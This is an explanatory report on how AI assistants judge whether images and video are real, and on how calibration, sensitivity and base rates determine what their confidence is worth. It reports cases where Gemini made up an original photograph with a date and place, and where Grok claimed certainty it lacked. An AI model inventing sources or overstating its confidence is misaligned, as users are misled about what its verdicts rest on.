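# How well general AI assistants judge whether images and video are real, and how sure they should be

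## What people ask when they ask whether a picture or clip is real

A general-purpose AI assistant is a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot or Grok, which runs inside the social network X. It accepts text, pictures and, in some cases, video. It runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images and text and writes text. The company usually adds tools that the model can call, such as web search or a watermark reader. Nobody designed these products mainly as forensic tools, but people show them a photo or clip and ask whether it is real. The assistant then gives a verdict: real, AI-generated, altered, miscaptioned or undecided.

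Fact-check requests are easiest to count on X, where anyone can tag Grok under a post and get a public answer. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand) found about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) put the number of people asking Grok at tens of thousands a day by March 2026. Requests increase during big news events. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Away from X, Google says its own checks for AI-made media have been used 50 million times, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*.

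The number of these requests that concern pictures is harder to estimate. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, drew a 10% sample of verification queries to Grok from January and February 2026 and used a language model to sort the answered ones by what was in dispute. About 5% concerned the authenticity of an image or video. This is probably an undercount, because the search terms were phrases like "is this true" and "fact-check this", which would miss a query that said only "is this real?" Even so, 5% of the 30,390 answered queries, multiplied by ten, is about 15,000 requests in two months. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, included "Is this real?" among their verification requests, which made up 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, but they did not separate requests about pictures from those about other claims.

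### Four questions in one phrase

The Indian fact-checking site Alt News collected some of the wordings people use with Grok. One user asks "is this real or AI?" and another asks whether a photo is "real or edited". These are already different questions, and there are more. Someone who asks whether a picture is real may want to know any of the following:

1. Did an AI system generate it?
2. Did someone alter a real photograph or recording?
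3. Does it show the event, place and time that the caption claims?
4. Does it come from the person or organisation named as its source?

Wack and Warren put AI-generated, doctored and miscontextualised media under a single label. This is harmless when counting requests but would be a problem when grading answers, because the correct answer for the same item can be yes to one question and no to another.

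Media is miscaptioned when no AI made it and nobody edited it, but it is presented as showing something else. Fact-checkers see this often. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), for example, covers a clip that circulated as Elon Musk's helicopter blocking a busy road so that he could get some food. The clip actually showed a medical helicopter at the scene of an accident. An assistant that replied "yes, this is real footage" would have been right on the first two questions, but the user would still have believed the story about Musk.

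A picture can be altered even when the event is real and the source is who it appears to be. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump posted a photograph of himself greeting Xi on the tarmac. Someone appears to have digitally removed both first ladies, leaving only the Trump aide Natalie Harp in the background, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*. In a second photograph from the visit, Trump looks stoic as a fighter jet flies over. ntv's *Trump soll Staatsbesuchs-Foto mit KI manipuliert haben* (2026) reports that his expression had actually slipped, and that experts believe AI was used to change it in the version he posted. A user who assumes a picture is real because the event happened and an official account posted it would misjudge both.

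### What an assistant has to go on

Some of the evidence comes with the upload, and the assistant has to fetch the rest. The table lists six kinds of evidence, the questions each bears on most, and whether a dedicated image detector in its basic form also has it.

| Evidence | Bears mostly on | Does a basic detector have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (and sound, in a clip) | Generation, alteration | Yes |
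| Text in the picture: signs, logos, dates | Event, source | Only as shapes |
| The user's caption or the post around the picture | Sets the claim to check | No |
| File metadata: camera, date, editing software | Alteration, event, source | No |
| Provenance signals | Generation, alteration, source | No |
| Web search | Event, source, and alteration if the original turns up | No |

The pixels are the only evidence available for every picture. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini users, suggests checking them for garbled text, mistakes in hands and teeth, inconsistent shadows and repetitive patterns. Metadata can be more specific because it may record the camera model and date, but a screenshot does not preserve the original file's metadata.

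Provenance signals are machine-readable evidence of where a file came from. The two main kinds are content credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made and edited, and watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which the generating tool hides in the pixels or the sound. An assistant learns a good deal from finding a signal but much less from finding none (a null result), partly because checkers tend to cover particular companies' tools. OpenAI's checker, for example, looks only for signals from OpenAI products. In a clip, the signal may be in only one track. Google gives the example of a video with a SynthID watermark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the visuals. In such cases, the assistant needs to answer "Is this real?" separately for the audio and the visuals.

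Web search is the main difference between an assistant and a detector, and it can help or hurt accuracy. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, a digital rights group focused on Iran, reports that some of Grok's accurate replies during the 2026 war cited professional fact-checkers. In such cases, the assistant may have relied entirely on the fact-checkers' work rather than on the pixels. But ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) also found that Grok gave the wrong time and location for footage, mistook real content for AI-generated material, and changed its answer with the language of the question. A published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several assistants both before and after it published its own articles on the fakes.

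An assistant usually answers in one paragraph of text, whatever evidence it used. When Google added a check for its SynthID watermark to Gemini, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explained that the assistant would also use "its own reasoning". A watermark reading and a guess about shadows are very different grounds for a verdict, but the assistant can state both with the same confidence.

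A dedicated detector has a narrower job. It is a program trained to tell generated images from real ones, and it takes in pixels and returns a score. A second Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) used such a score alongside other evidence. At the end of November 2026 an X account posted a video of downtown San Francisco under water, and the commercial detector Hive Moderation rated it 99.6% likely to be AI-made. Lead Stories also reported that the video had appeared on TikTok with an AI label and that no established news outlet had reported flooding near the Transamerica Pyramid. The detector could not have used either fact. Its score bears on whether the video was generated, while the missing news reports bear on whether there was any flood. If someone had run the helicopter clip through the same detector, the best possible result would have been a low score, which would not have shown that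 the caption was false.

### The state dinner photograph

On 24 September 2026, Trump hosted a state dinner for Xi at the White House. By the next morning, a photograph of the head table was spreading on X. It appeared to show Trump giving a toast while Elon Musk, at the far left, balanced silverware on his finger. In *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) showed the picture to four assistants. Grok called it real, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said there was not enough evidence either way. Novak then published the original, a photograph Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images, which had been altered to make the viral version.

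Grok's answer is the most instructive because it included reasons. When pressed a last time, Grok said that it was "sure", that it saw no sign of manipulation, and that "the people, clothing, room, and moment all line up with the documented event". Most of that was true, since the dinner took place and these people attended. It is a respectable answer to question 3.

As an answer to question 2 it is close to worthless, and it helps to see exactly why. How far a piece of evidence E should shift the odds between two hypotheses depends on how likely E is under each:

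odds(authentic : altered) after E = odds before E × P(E if authentic) / P(E if altered)

Here E is the match between the picture and the documented dinner. An altered copy of a genuine photograph keeps the original's guests, clothes and room, so E is about as likely whether or not the picture was altered. The fraction is therefore close to one, and the odds barely change.

The same check works well against wholly generated pictures. Another fake of the same dinner put Jeff Bezos at the head table, and a third Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) pointed out that Bezos had not sat there. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 viral pictures of a dinner like this, 80 are authentic, 10 are altered copies and 10 are wholly generated. Suppose also that all the authentic and altered pictures match the known facts, as do 2 of the generated ones. A picture that passes the check is then authentic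 with probability 80/92, or about 87%, up from 80% before the check. Even if the check caught every generated picture, the probability would be only 80/90, or about 89%, because the altered copies would still pass. To justify saying "I'm sure it's real", Grok would have needed another kind of evidence, such as a matching copy from the photographer or agency, or a valid content credential covering the file from the camera onwards.

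Musk had been filmed doing something similar with his cutlery at a dinner in March 2025, which made it harder to tell whether this scene was real. The earlier footage makes the scene plausible, but a forger would have chosen it because it was plausible.

Gemini's answer also included a reason for rejecting the picture, which was that Musk's fork and spoon were held awkwardly, "with the tines and bowl appearing warped and fused". This evidence is relevant because it bears on whether the picture was altered. Its strength depends on how often authentic photographs show the same thing, and two pieces of cutlery in one hand, small in the frame and compressed by a social network, might well look fused in one. Novak noticed other oddities: Musk's face looked plastic, and Cook's, across the table, had warped. Several independent flaws justify more confidence than one. The Getty original justifies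 more confidence than all of them together, but no answer that Novak quotes refers to it.

Novak reports ChatGPT's verdict but not its reasons. ChatGPT may have found the original, noticed the faces, or simply tended to answer "fake". The verdict is correct in each case, but near-certainty would be justified only if ChatGPT had found the original.

Copilot's answer looks the most modest, but whether it was justified depends on what Copilot had tried. From a quick look at the image alone, "not enough evidence" is a defensible answer. But the authentic photograph was widely available online. If Copilot could search for images and did not, it lacked enough evidence only because it hadn't looked for more.

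It is also somewhat unclear what the ideal answer would have been. Novak's captions describe the picture both as AI-generated and as altered, and both descriptions are fair. The damage to Cook's face, well away from the silverware, suggests that an AI tool redrew more of the frame than it needed to for the joke. A grader who accepted only one description would mark down good answers that used the other.

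This evidence comes from one picture and a handful of questions, so it can't be used to rank the four products. An assistant that called every picture fake would have matched ChatGPT and Gemini here, but it would also have wrongly told anyone checking the Getty original that it was fake.

A later test by the same journalist shows more clearly the difference between being right and having good reason to be certain. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), Gizmodo used Google's tools to make a picture of Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot, then uploaded it to Gemini. Gemini correctly labelled the image "artificially generated or edited". Its answer also dated the original photograph, without Grimace, to March 2024 and placed it at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach, but Novak could find no such photograph.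 When asked to produce it, Gemini linked to a post showing the two men shaking hands.

Good evidence was available for the first statement, since Google's tools watermark what they make. But a SynthID watermark shows only that Google's AI created or edited all or part of an image. It cannot distinguish a generated scene from a real photograph with a mascot added, so it cannot answer questions 1 and 2 separately. Gemini answered them by inventing an original photograph, with a month and a location, and did not indicate which of its claims went beyond the evidence.

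Users seldom get much help in finding that point. Wack and Warren examined Grok answers, mostly about factual claims, and found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. A user can sometimes check the reasons behind a single verdict, as Novak did. But knowing whether to trust an assistant's "I'm sure" in general requires many verdicts, enough to measure its calibration, or how often it is right when it says it is sure.

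## What it means for a verdict to be calibrated

If an assistant says it is 70% sure that a photo is AI-generated and the photo turns out to be real, 70% may still have been a fair reading of the evidence. The idea of calibration comes from the literature on forecasting, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) explains it with rain. One wet or dry day can't show whether a forecast of 70% was correct, but someone can check whether it rained on about 70% of all the days on which the forecaster said 70%.

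The same definition works for verdicts. An assistant is calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it states,

P(verdict is right | stated confidence is p) = p

An assistant is overconfident at p if less than a fraction p of the verdicts it gives with confidence p are right. Confidence is the chance it gives that its verdict is right, not the chance that the picture is AI-generated. If "real" and "AI-generated" are the only options, an assistant that answers "real, with a 30% chance of AI" has given the verdict "real" at 70% confidence.

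A person can be well calibrated without being accurate. If half the pictures in a set are AI-generated, someone who judges each one by tossing a coin and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their verdicts don't help anyone tell which pictures are real.

Some researchers use a weaker test that compares only average confidence with overall accuracy. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of psychological research, counts a person as calibrated if they believe they got 75% of the items right and did get 75% right. An assistant can pass this test even if its individual confidence levels are wrong. For example, if it says 100% on half the images and 60% on the other half, and is right on 80% of each half, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

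### Putting a number on the gap

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, the tester takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by the number of verdicts in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

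Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in bin k and N is the total. A score of zero is perfect. Where one large gap would do serious harm, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also checking the largest gap in any bin, since an average can hide it.

ECE has some well-known faults. Because it uses absolute values, it is the same for an assistant that is 15 points overconfident and one that is 15 points underconfident. It also depends heavily on how many bins the tester chose, as *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns. Opposite errors can cancel out in wide bins, while narrow bins hold so few verdicts that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, a perfectly calibrated assistant that says 80% on ten images will get exactly eight of them right only about 30% of the time.

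Luck of this kind can inflate published calibration errors. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) reports a study in which 195 people judged short videos and rated their confidence. The ECEs, computed per person, averaged 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes. Much of that error could be luck, because each person judged only two videos of each kind. A perfectly calibrated person who says 80% on both videos will get both right 64% of the time (a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy), one right 32% of the time (a gap of 0.3) and neither right 4% of the time (a gap of 0.8), so their expected ECE is about 0.26. The comparison between real videos and deepfakes is somewhat better evidence of miscalibration, because people were equally confident about both but were right on 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes.

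The Brier score avoids bins altogether. Score each verdict o = 1 if it was right and o = 0 if it was wrong, let f be the stated confidence, and average the squared differences:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and an assistant that always says 50% scores 0.25. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, an assistant gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability each time. By contrast, a developer could get a good ECE by having the assistant state its average accuracy on every image.

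A Brier score mixes several things together, but it is possible to take them apart. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard split:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration term − resolution

If a is the assistant's overall accuracy, the outcome variance is a(1 − a). The calibration term is like ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is high if the assistant is nearly always right when it says 95% and often wrong when it says 60%, and zero if accuracy is the same at every level.

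### Three assistants that are right equally often

Suppose three assistants each judge the same 100 images and get 80 right. Assistant A gives 95% confidence every time, and assistant B always gives 80%. Assistant C gives 98% on 50 images, of which it gets 49 right, and 62% on the other 50, of which it gets 31 right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | always 95% | always 80% | 98% or 62% |
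| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1825 | 0.16 | 0.1276 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

A states 95% confidence in every verdict, so its squared error is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 when it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is wrong. It is right 80% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. B is also right 80% of the time but states 80% confidence, so its score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The outcome variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both, and both have zero resolution because neither varies its confidence. The difference between their scores, 0.0225, is therefore A's calibration term, (0.95 − 0.8)².

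B is more honest than A about how often it is wrong, but neither assistant's answers help a user find the mistakes. A user of B can expect about 20 mistakes in 100 verdicts but can't tell which 20 are wrong. With C, 19 of the 20 mistakes are among the 50 images where it said 62%, so a user who double-checked only those would catch nearly all of them. C is therefore far more useful than B, even though both are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated.

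The last row of the table gives the error-detection AUROC, which measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help identify wrong verdicts, and 1 means every right verdict came with more confidence than every wrong one.

An observer can have a high error-detection AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers 60% of questions correctly, rating her confidence at 90% for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her ECE is a very poor 0.38, but her AUROC is a perfect 1. Anyone who knew this pattern could remove all her errors by discarding the answers she rated at 80%. Comparisons between assistants need caution because error-detection AUROC tends to rise with performance on the task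 itself. If an assistant is only guessing, its right answers are right by chance, so its confidence can't separate them from the wrong ones.

Conversely, a model can be well calibrated even when its confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had a small VLM name dishes in food photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 test conditions. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time, so its ECE was fairly low, but its AUROC was 0.49, about chance. The low ECE depended on the photographs being easy. When Ferdous darkened them severely, accuracy fell to 22%, stated confidence stayed at 87%, and ECE rose to 0.65.

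### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

None of the figures so far shows which way an assistant errs. An assistant that calls too many real photographs fake and one that lets too many fakes pass can have the same accuracy. Researchers who study perception use two further measures to separate how well an observer tells things apart from which answer it favours. Let H be the hit rate, the share of AI images that the assistant calls AI, and let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of real images that it calls AI. In the form used by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*,

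d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The formulas assume that every image gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is AI-generated. These amounts form one bell curve for real images and another, centred on a higher value, for AI images. The observer answers "AI" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. It is negative for an observer that leans towards "AI" and positive for one that leans towards "real".

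A checker that catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 10% of real ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A more cautious checker that catches 50% of AI images and wrongly flags 0.52% of real ones has the same d′ but a c of 1.28. The two separate AI images from real ones equally well and differ only in their cut-off, yet on a set that is half AI-generated, the first is right 90% of the time and the second 75%. According to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, a high d′ likewise means high ability in people, even if an extreme bias leaves few of their answers correct.

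Both formulas break down at perfect scores because z(1) is infinite, so Kim and colleagues add half a case to each count. This standard correction has a large effect when scores are near perfect. For one model that caught every AI portrait, it lowered d′ from 5.50 to 3.41.

Neither d′ nor c uses stated confidence, so neither can show whether an assistant is calibrated. Some papers use the word "calibration" for the criterion, which can mislead readers. The full title of Kim and colleagues' paper ends "but not their calibration", meaning that people's criteria are near zero while the models' are not. The same paper also compares stated confidence with accuracy, and one of the newest models had an average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, despite a criterion of +0.44.

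*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) is also mainly about the cut-off. Detectors often call fake images real, and the paper's remedy is a learned correction to the detector's score that moves its decision boundary. This can also change the probability the score stands for, so the two meanings of calibration overlap a little. But the improvement claimed in the title is in accuracy, which can rise without the detector's confidence becoming any more trustworthy.

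"Resolution" also has two meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Assistant C above has a resolution of about 20 percentage points by that definition and 0.0324 in the Brier split.

### How the base rate changes what a verdict is worth

Hit rates and false-alarm rates measure how often an assistant calls an image AI-generated when the tester already knows its origin. A user has only the verdict and wants to know the chance that it is right. That chance depends on those two rates and on the base rate, the share of AI-generated images among all those people ask about.

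Call the base rate π. Out of N images, πN are AI-generated, and the assistant calls πHN of those "AI". The other (1 − π)N are real, and it calls (1 − π)FN of those "AI" too. So the share of its "AI" verdicts that are right is

P(AI-generated | verdict "AI") = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The checker described earlier catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If it judges 1,000 images and half are AI-generated, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its "AI" verdicts are right. If only one in twenty is AI-generated, the same checker with the same error rates correctly flags 45 of the 50 AI images and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 real ones. Only 45 of its 140 "AI" verdicts, or 32%, are then right.

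| Share of images that are AI-generated | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

An "AI" verdict from this checker is nine times as likely for an AI image as for a real one, so by the odds formula from the state dinner example, it multiplies the odds that an image is AI by nine. Even odds become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, which is a probability of 32%.

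When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more fakes. If one image in twenty is AI-generated, a checker that catches every fake but also flags 10% of real images is right in 34% of its "AI" verdicts. One that catches only 90% of fakes but flags just 1% of real images is right in 83%. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that, with the same 90% and 1% rates, fewer than half of the flags are right if one item in a hundred is synthetic.

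When fakes are rare, a neutral criterion can lead to more mistakes than one that leans towards "real". The cautious checker above, which has a strong lean of this kind, did much worse than the even-handed checker on a balanced set. But among 1,000 images with 50 AI-generated ones, it misses 25 fakes and wrongly flags about 5 real images, so it makes about 30 mistakes, while the even-handed checker makes 100. About 83% of the cautious checker's "AI" verdicts are right. Whether missing half of the fakes is acceptable depends on what the user stands to lose.

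A checker can have an ECE of zero even when its stated confidence is wrong for each kind of verdict. The even-handed checker is right on 90% of AI-generated images and 90% of real ones, so it is right on 90% of images at every base rate. If it attaches "90% confident" to every verdict, its ECE is zero. But when one image in twenty is AI-generated, an "AI-generated, 90% confident" verdict has only a 32% chance of being right, while a "real" verdict has a 99.4% chance. ECE pools both kinds of verdict, so the overconfidence in the first cancels the underconfidence in the second.

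Gupta and Ramdas describe this problem in general terms. In their example, a system gives two different diagnoses, each with 60% confidence. One is right 20% of the time and the other always, so the system is right 60% of the time overall and its ECE is zero. Yet no patient ever receives a figure that fits their case. Their remedy is to calculate the gap separately for each verdict:

P(verdict is right | the verdict given, and stated confidence is p) = p

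On this stricter test, the checker's calibration error at a base rate of one in twenty is 0.16 instead of zero. This is the definition that matters to users, because they always see the verdict together with the confidence.

People get this arithmetic wrong with real data, even though most of it is elementary. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran one detector over three pools of candidate events and checked its detections against an official index. In the two pools where true events were common, 91% and 100% of detections were real. Someone who extrapolated from these pools to the third, where true events were rare, would have predicted 95.5%, but the actual figure was 18.3%. The formula above came within 3.3% of the actual figure in all three pools. For AI images, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, estimate that if one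 image in a hundred were AI-generated, about nine in ten alerts from their combination of detectors would be false.

Whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate depends on how common AI-generated images are. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on detectors of AI-written text, explains that readers can treat a score as a probability only if they know the base rate used to calibrate it. Suppose an assistant's "AI" verdicts at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time on a test with equal numbers of real and AI-generated images. If only one image in twenty is AI-generated, the same verdicts are right only about 84% of the time.

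There is no single base rate that an assistant should assume. People checking viral war footage probably face a very different mix of real and fake material from people checking a relative's holiday photos, so an assistant could be well calibrated for one group and badly overconfident for the other. The formula also assumes that H and F stay fixed as the mix changes, which is doubtful. People tend to ask about pictures that look odd, and real photographs that look odd are probably more likely than most to cause false alarms.

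### Confidence in words

Many answers contain no percentage. Grok told Novak that it was "sure" about the state dinner photograph, and another assistant may say that a clip is "almost certainly fake". Calibration still applies to such phrases. A tester can collect all the verdicts that use "almost certainly" and count how many were right, but it is hard to know what percentage to compare the result with. If 85% were right, the assistant was overconfident only if "almost certainly" means more than 85% likely.

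*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three common ways of turning phrases into numbers. Researchers can take values from human ratings of each phrase, learn values from a small set of answers, or ask another language model to judge the phrase in context. Overconfidence is the gap between what readers take a phrase to mean, which human ratings show, and how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, which values fitted to graded answers show. A tester who used only fitted values would find almost any assistant well calibrated, because the fitting removes this gap, but users would still read "almost certainly" in the ordinary way.

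Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier research to compile the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases. They then fitted a second set of values to the right and wrong answers that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave on science questions. "Almost certain" was 0.92 for people and 0.68 for the model, and "very likely" was 0.85 and 0.36. On these figures, a reader who took either phrase in its usual sense would be far too confident in the model's answer.

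The exact numbers are rough, though. The fitted value for "likely" was 0, but GPT-4o is surely not always wrong when it says "likely". The fit used only 300 questions from each dataset, and some phrases may have come up only a few times. The human values are rough too. "Absolutely certain" has the same 0.92 as "almost certain", and "sure" has 0.83, slightly below "very likely". On that scale, Grok's "sure" allowed for about a one in six chance of error, but most people would probably have read it as more certain than that.

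Readers also disagree about how much confidence a sentence expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) accept both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They paid people to rate 10,000 whole sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But they had first discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from people who understood the sentence differently, so 7 points likely understates how far the predictions would be from any one reader's view.

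The phrase also has to refer to a definite claim, because "almost certainly fake" could mean generated, altered or miscaptioned. A flat statement such as "this photo is real" has no hedge to look up in a table. Tao and colleagues treat such statements as high confidence, which seems correct, since a reader who gets no warning has no reason to expect one answer in five to be wrong.

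## Accuracy, bias and stated confidence in tests on still images

Two studies from 2026 compare models with people on the same still images. Kim and colleagues used face portraits. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Both groups sent the images directly to the underlying VLMs, with no caption, web search or watermark reader, so they tested what the models can do with pixels alone.

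### Nineteen models and 1,667 adults judge portraits

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 recreate 70 real portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of photographs. Each generator wrote a description of the photograph and then made a picture from it. The researchers used four of the 70 faces for practice, which left 66 real photographs and 132 AI versions of the same faces. Observers saw one picture at a time and answered "real" or "AI".

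The adults, aged 20 to 69, practised on four labelled pictures and then judged 20, half of them AI-generated. They were right 85% of the time, but accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their 20s to 65.9% among those in their 60s. They volunteered through online communities, so the sample probably overrepresents people who enjoy this sort of puzzle.

Each model got the same four labelled pictures as examples and then judged all 198 portraits, giving an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Two-thirds of the portraits were AI-generated, so the main score is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on real portraits and on AI-generated ones.

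In June 2026 the best of 14 models were about as good as adults in their 20s and 30s. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored about 87%. Four weeks later the team tested five new models, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% on this run, but over five more runs with other labelled examples it averaged 91.9%, close to Sol's 92.1%. No June model averaged more than 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0%, almost 23 points below Sonnet 4.6, despite being more expensive.

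The leading models made very different kinds of mistakes. The table shows their results alongside those of the two models with the strongest biases. The d′ values for Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, are calculated from the published error rates.

| Observer | AI portraits caught | Real portraits called AI | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
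| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |
| Adults, all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% | 0.9 to 2.3 by age | about 0 |

Fable 5 separated AI portraits from real ones better than any other observer, but it called almost a quarter of the real photographs AI. Assuming normal distributions, a neutral cut-off with the same sensitivity (d′) would give it a balanced accuracy of about 96%. Older people did worse than younger ones because their d′ was lower, not because they were more inclined to call pictures real or AI.

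These scores may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. The real photographs have been public for years, and the AI versions have been online since August 2025, in files whose layout shows which images are real. Both could therefore have been in the newer models' training data. The fakes were also a year old by the time of the test.

### What an "AI" verdict from the two leaders is worth

Suppose that only one in twenty of the pictures people ask about is AI-generated, and that both leaders keep the error rates they had on the portraits. Out of 1,000 pictures, the base-rate formula gives:

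| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI pictures flagged, out of 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Real pictures flagged, out of 950 | 216 | 14 |
| "AI" verdicts that are right | 19% | 75% |
| "Real" verdicts that are right | 100% | 99.3% |

Sol and Fable 5 are about four points apart in balanced accuracy, but an "AI" verdict from Sol is four times as likely to be right as one from Fable 5. Fable 5 is better for someone who mainly wants to be sure that a picture it accepts is genuine, but it also wrongly labels a great many genuine pictures as AI.

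The 75% figure depends heavily on a single photograph. Sol labelled one of the 66 real portraits as AI. A second false alarm would have lowered the figure to 60%, and with no false alarms it would have been 100%, which is not credible. Sol made no false alarms when Kim and colleagues ran it again at its highest reasoning effort. A standard 95% interval for a false-alarm rate of one in 66 is about 0.3% to 8%, so the share of Sol's "AI" verdicts that are right could be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

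Fable 5's figure comes from 15 false alarms, and the same calculation gives a narrower range of 13% to 27%. But this was the worst of its six runs. It averaged 91.9% on the other five, so it can't have labelled more than about 16% of real portraits as AI in those runs. At that rate, about a quarter of its "AI" verdicts would be right, which is still far too few to justify the word "sure".

### Stated confidence on the portraits

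Most of the June models were overconfident. Kim and colleagues measured this by subtracting balanced accuracy from average stated confidence. Llama 4 Maverick was 29 points too confident and Mistral Medium 3.1 was 28. The July models had much smaller gaps. Sol was 0.1 points too confident, and Fable 5 was 5.7 points not confident enough.

The size of these gaps depends on the mix of pictures. Llama called nearly every portrait real, but only a third were, so it was right on 89 of the 198, or 45%. Its average confidence was 87.5%, so on the pictures it actually judged, it was overconfident by about 43 points instead of 29. On the same pictures, Sol was overconfident by about 2 points and Fable 5 was underconfident by about 9.5.

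A gap near zero does not show that Sol is calibrated at each level of confidence or for each kind of verdict. Sol was right in 115 of its 116 "AI" verdicts (99%) and 65 of its 82 "real" verdicts (79%). If it had stated about 93% confidence every time, its average gap would have been the same, but it would have been underconfident by 6 points in its "AI" verdicts and overconfident by 14 points in its "real" ones.

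On average, Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, a difference called resolution. Given its 18 mistakes, this implies an average confidence of roughly 94% on right verdicts and 85% on wrong ones. Seventeen of the mistakes were AI portraits that it called real. A user who saw "real, 85%" would have had only a slight warning that the verdict might be wrong.

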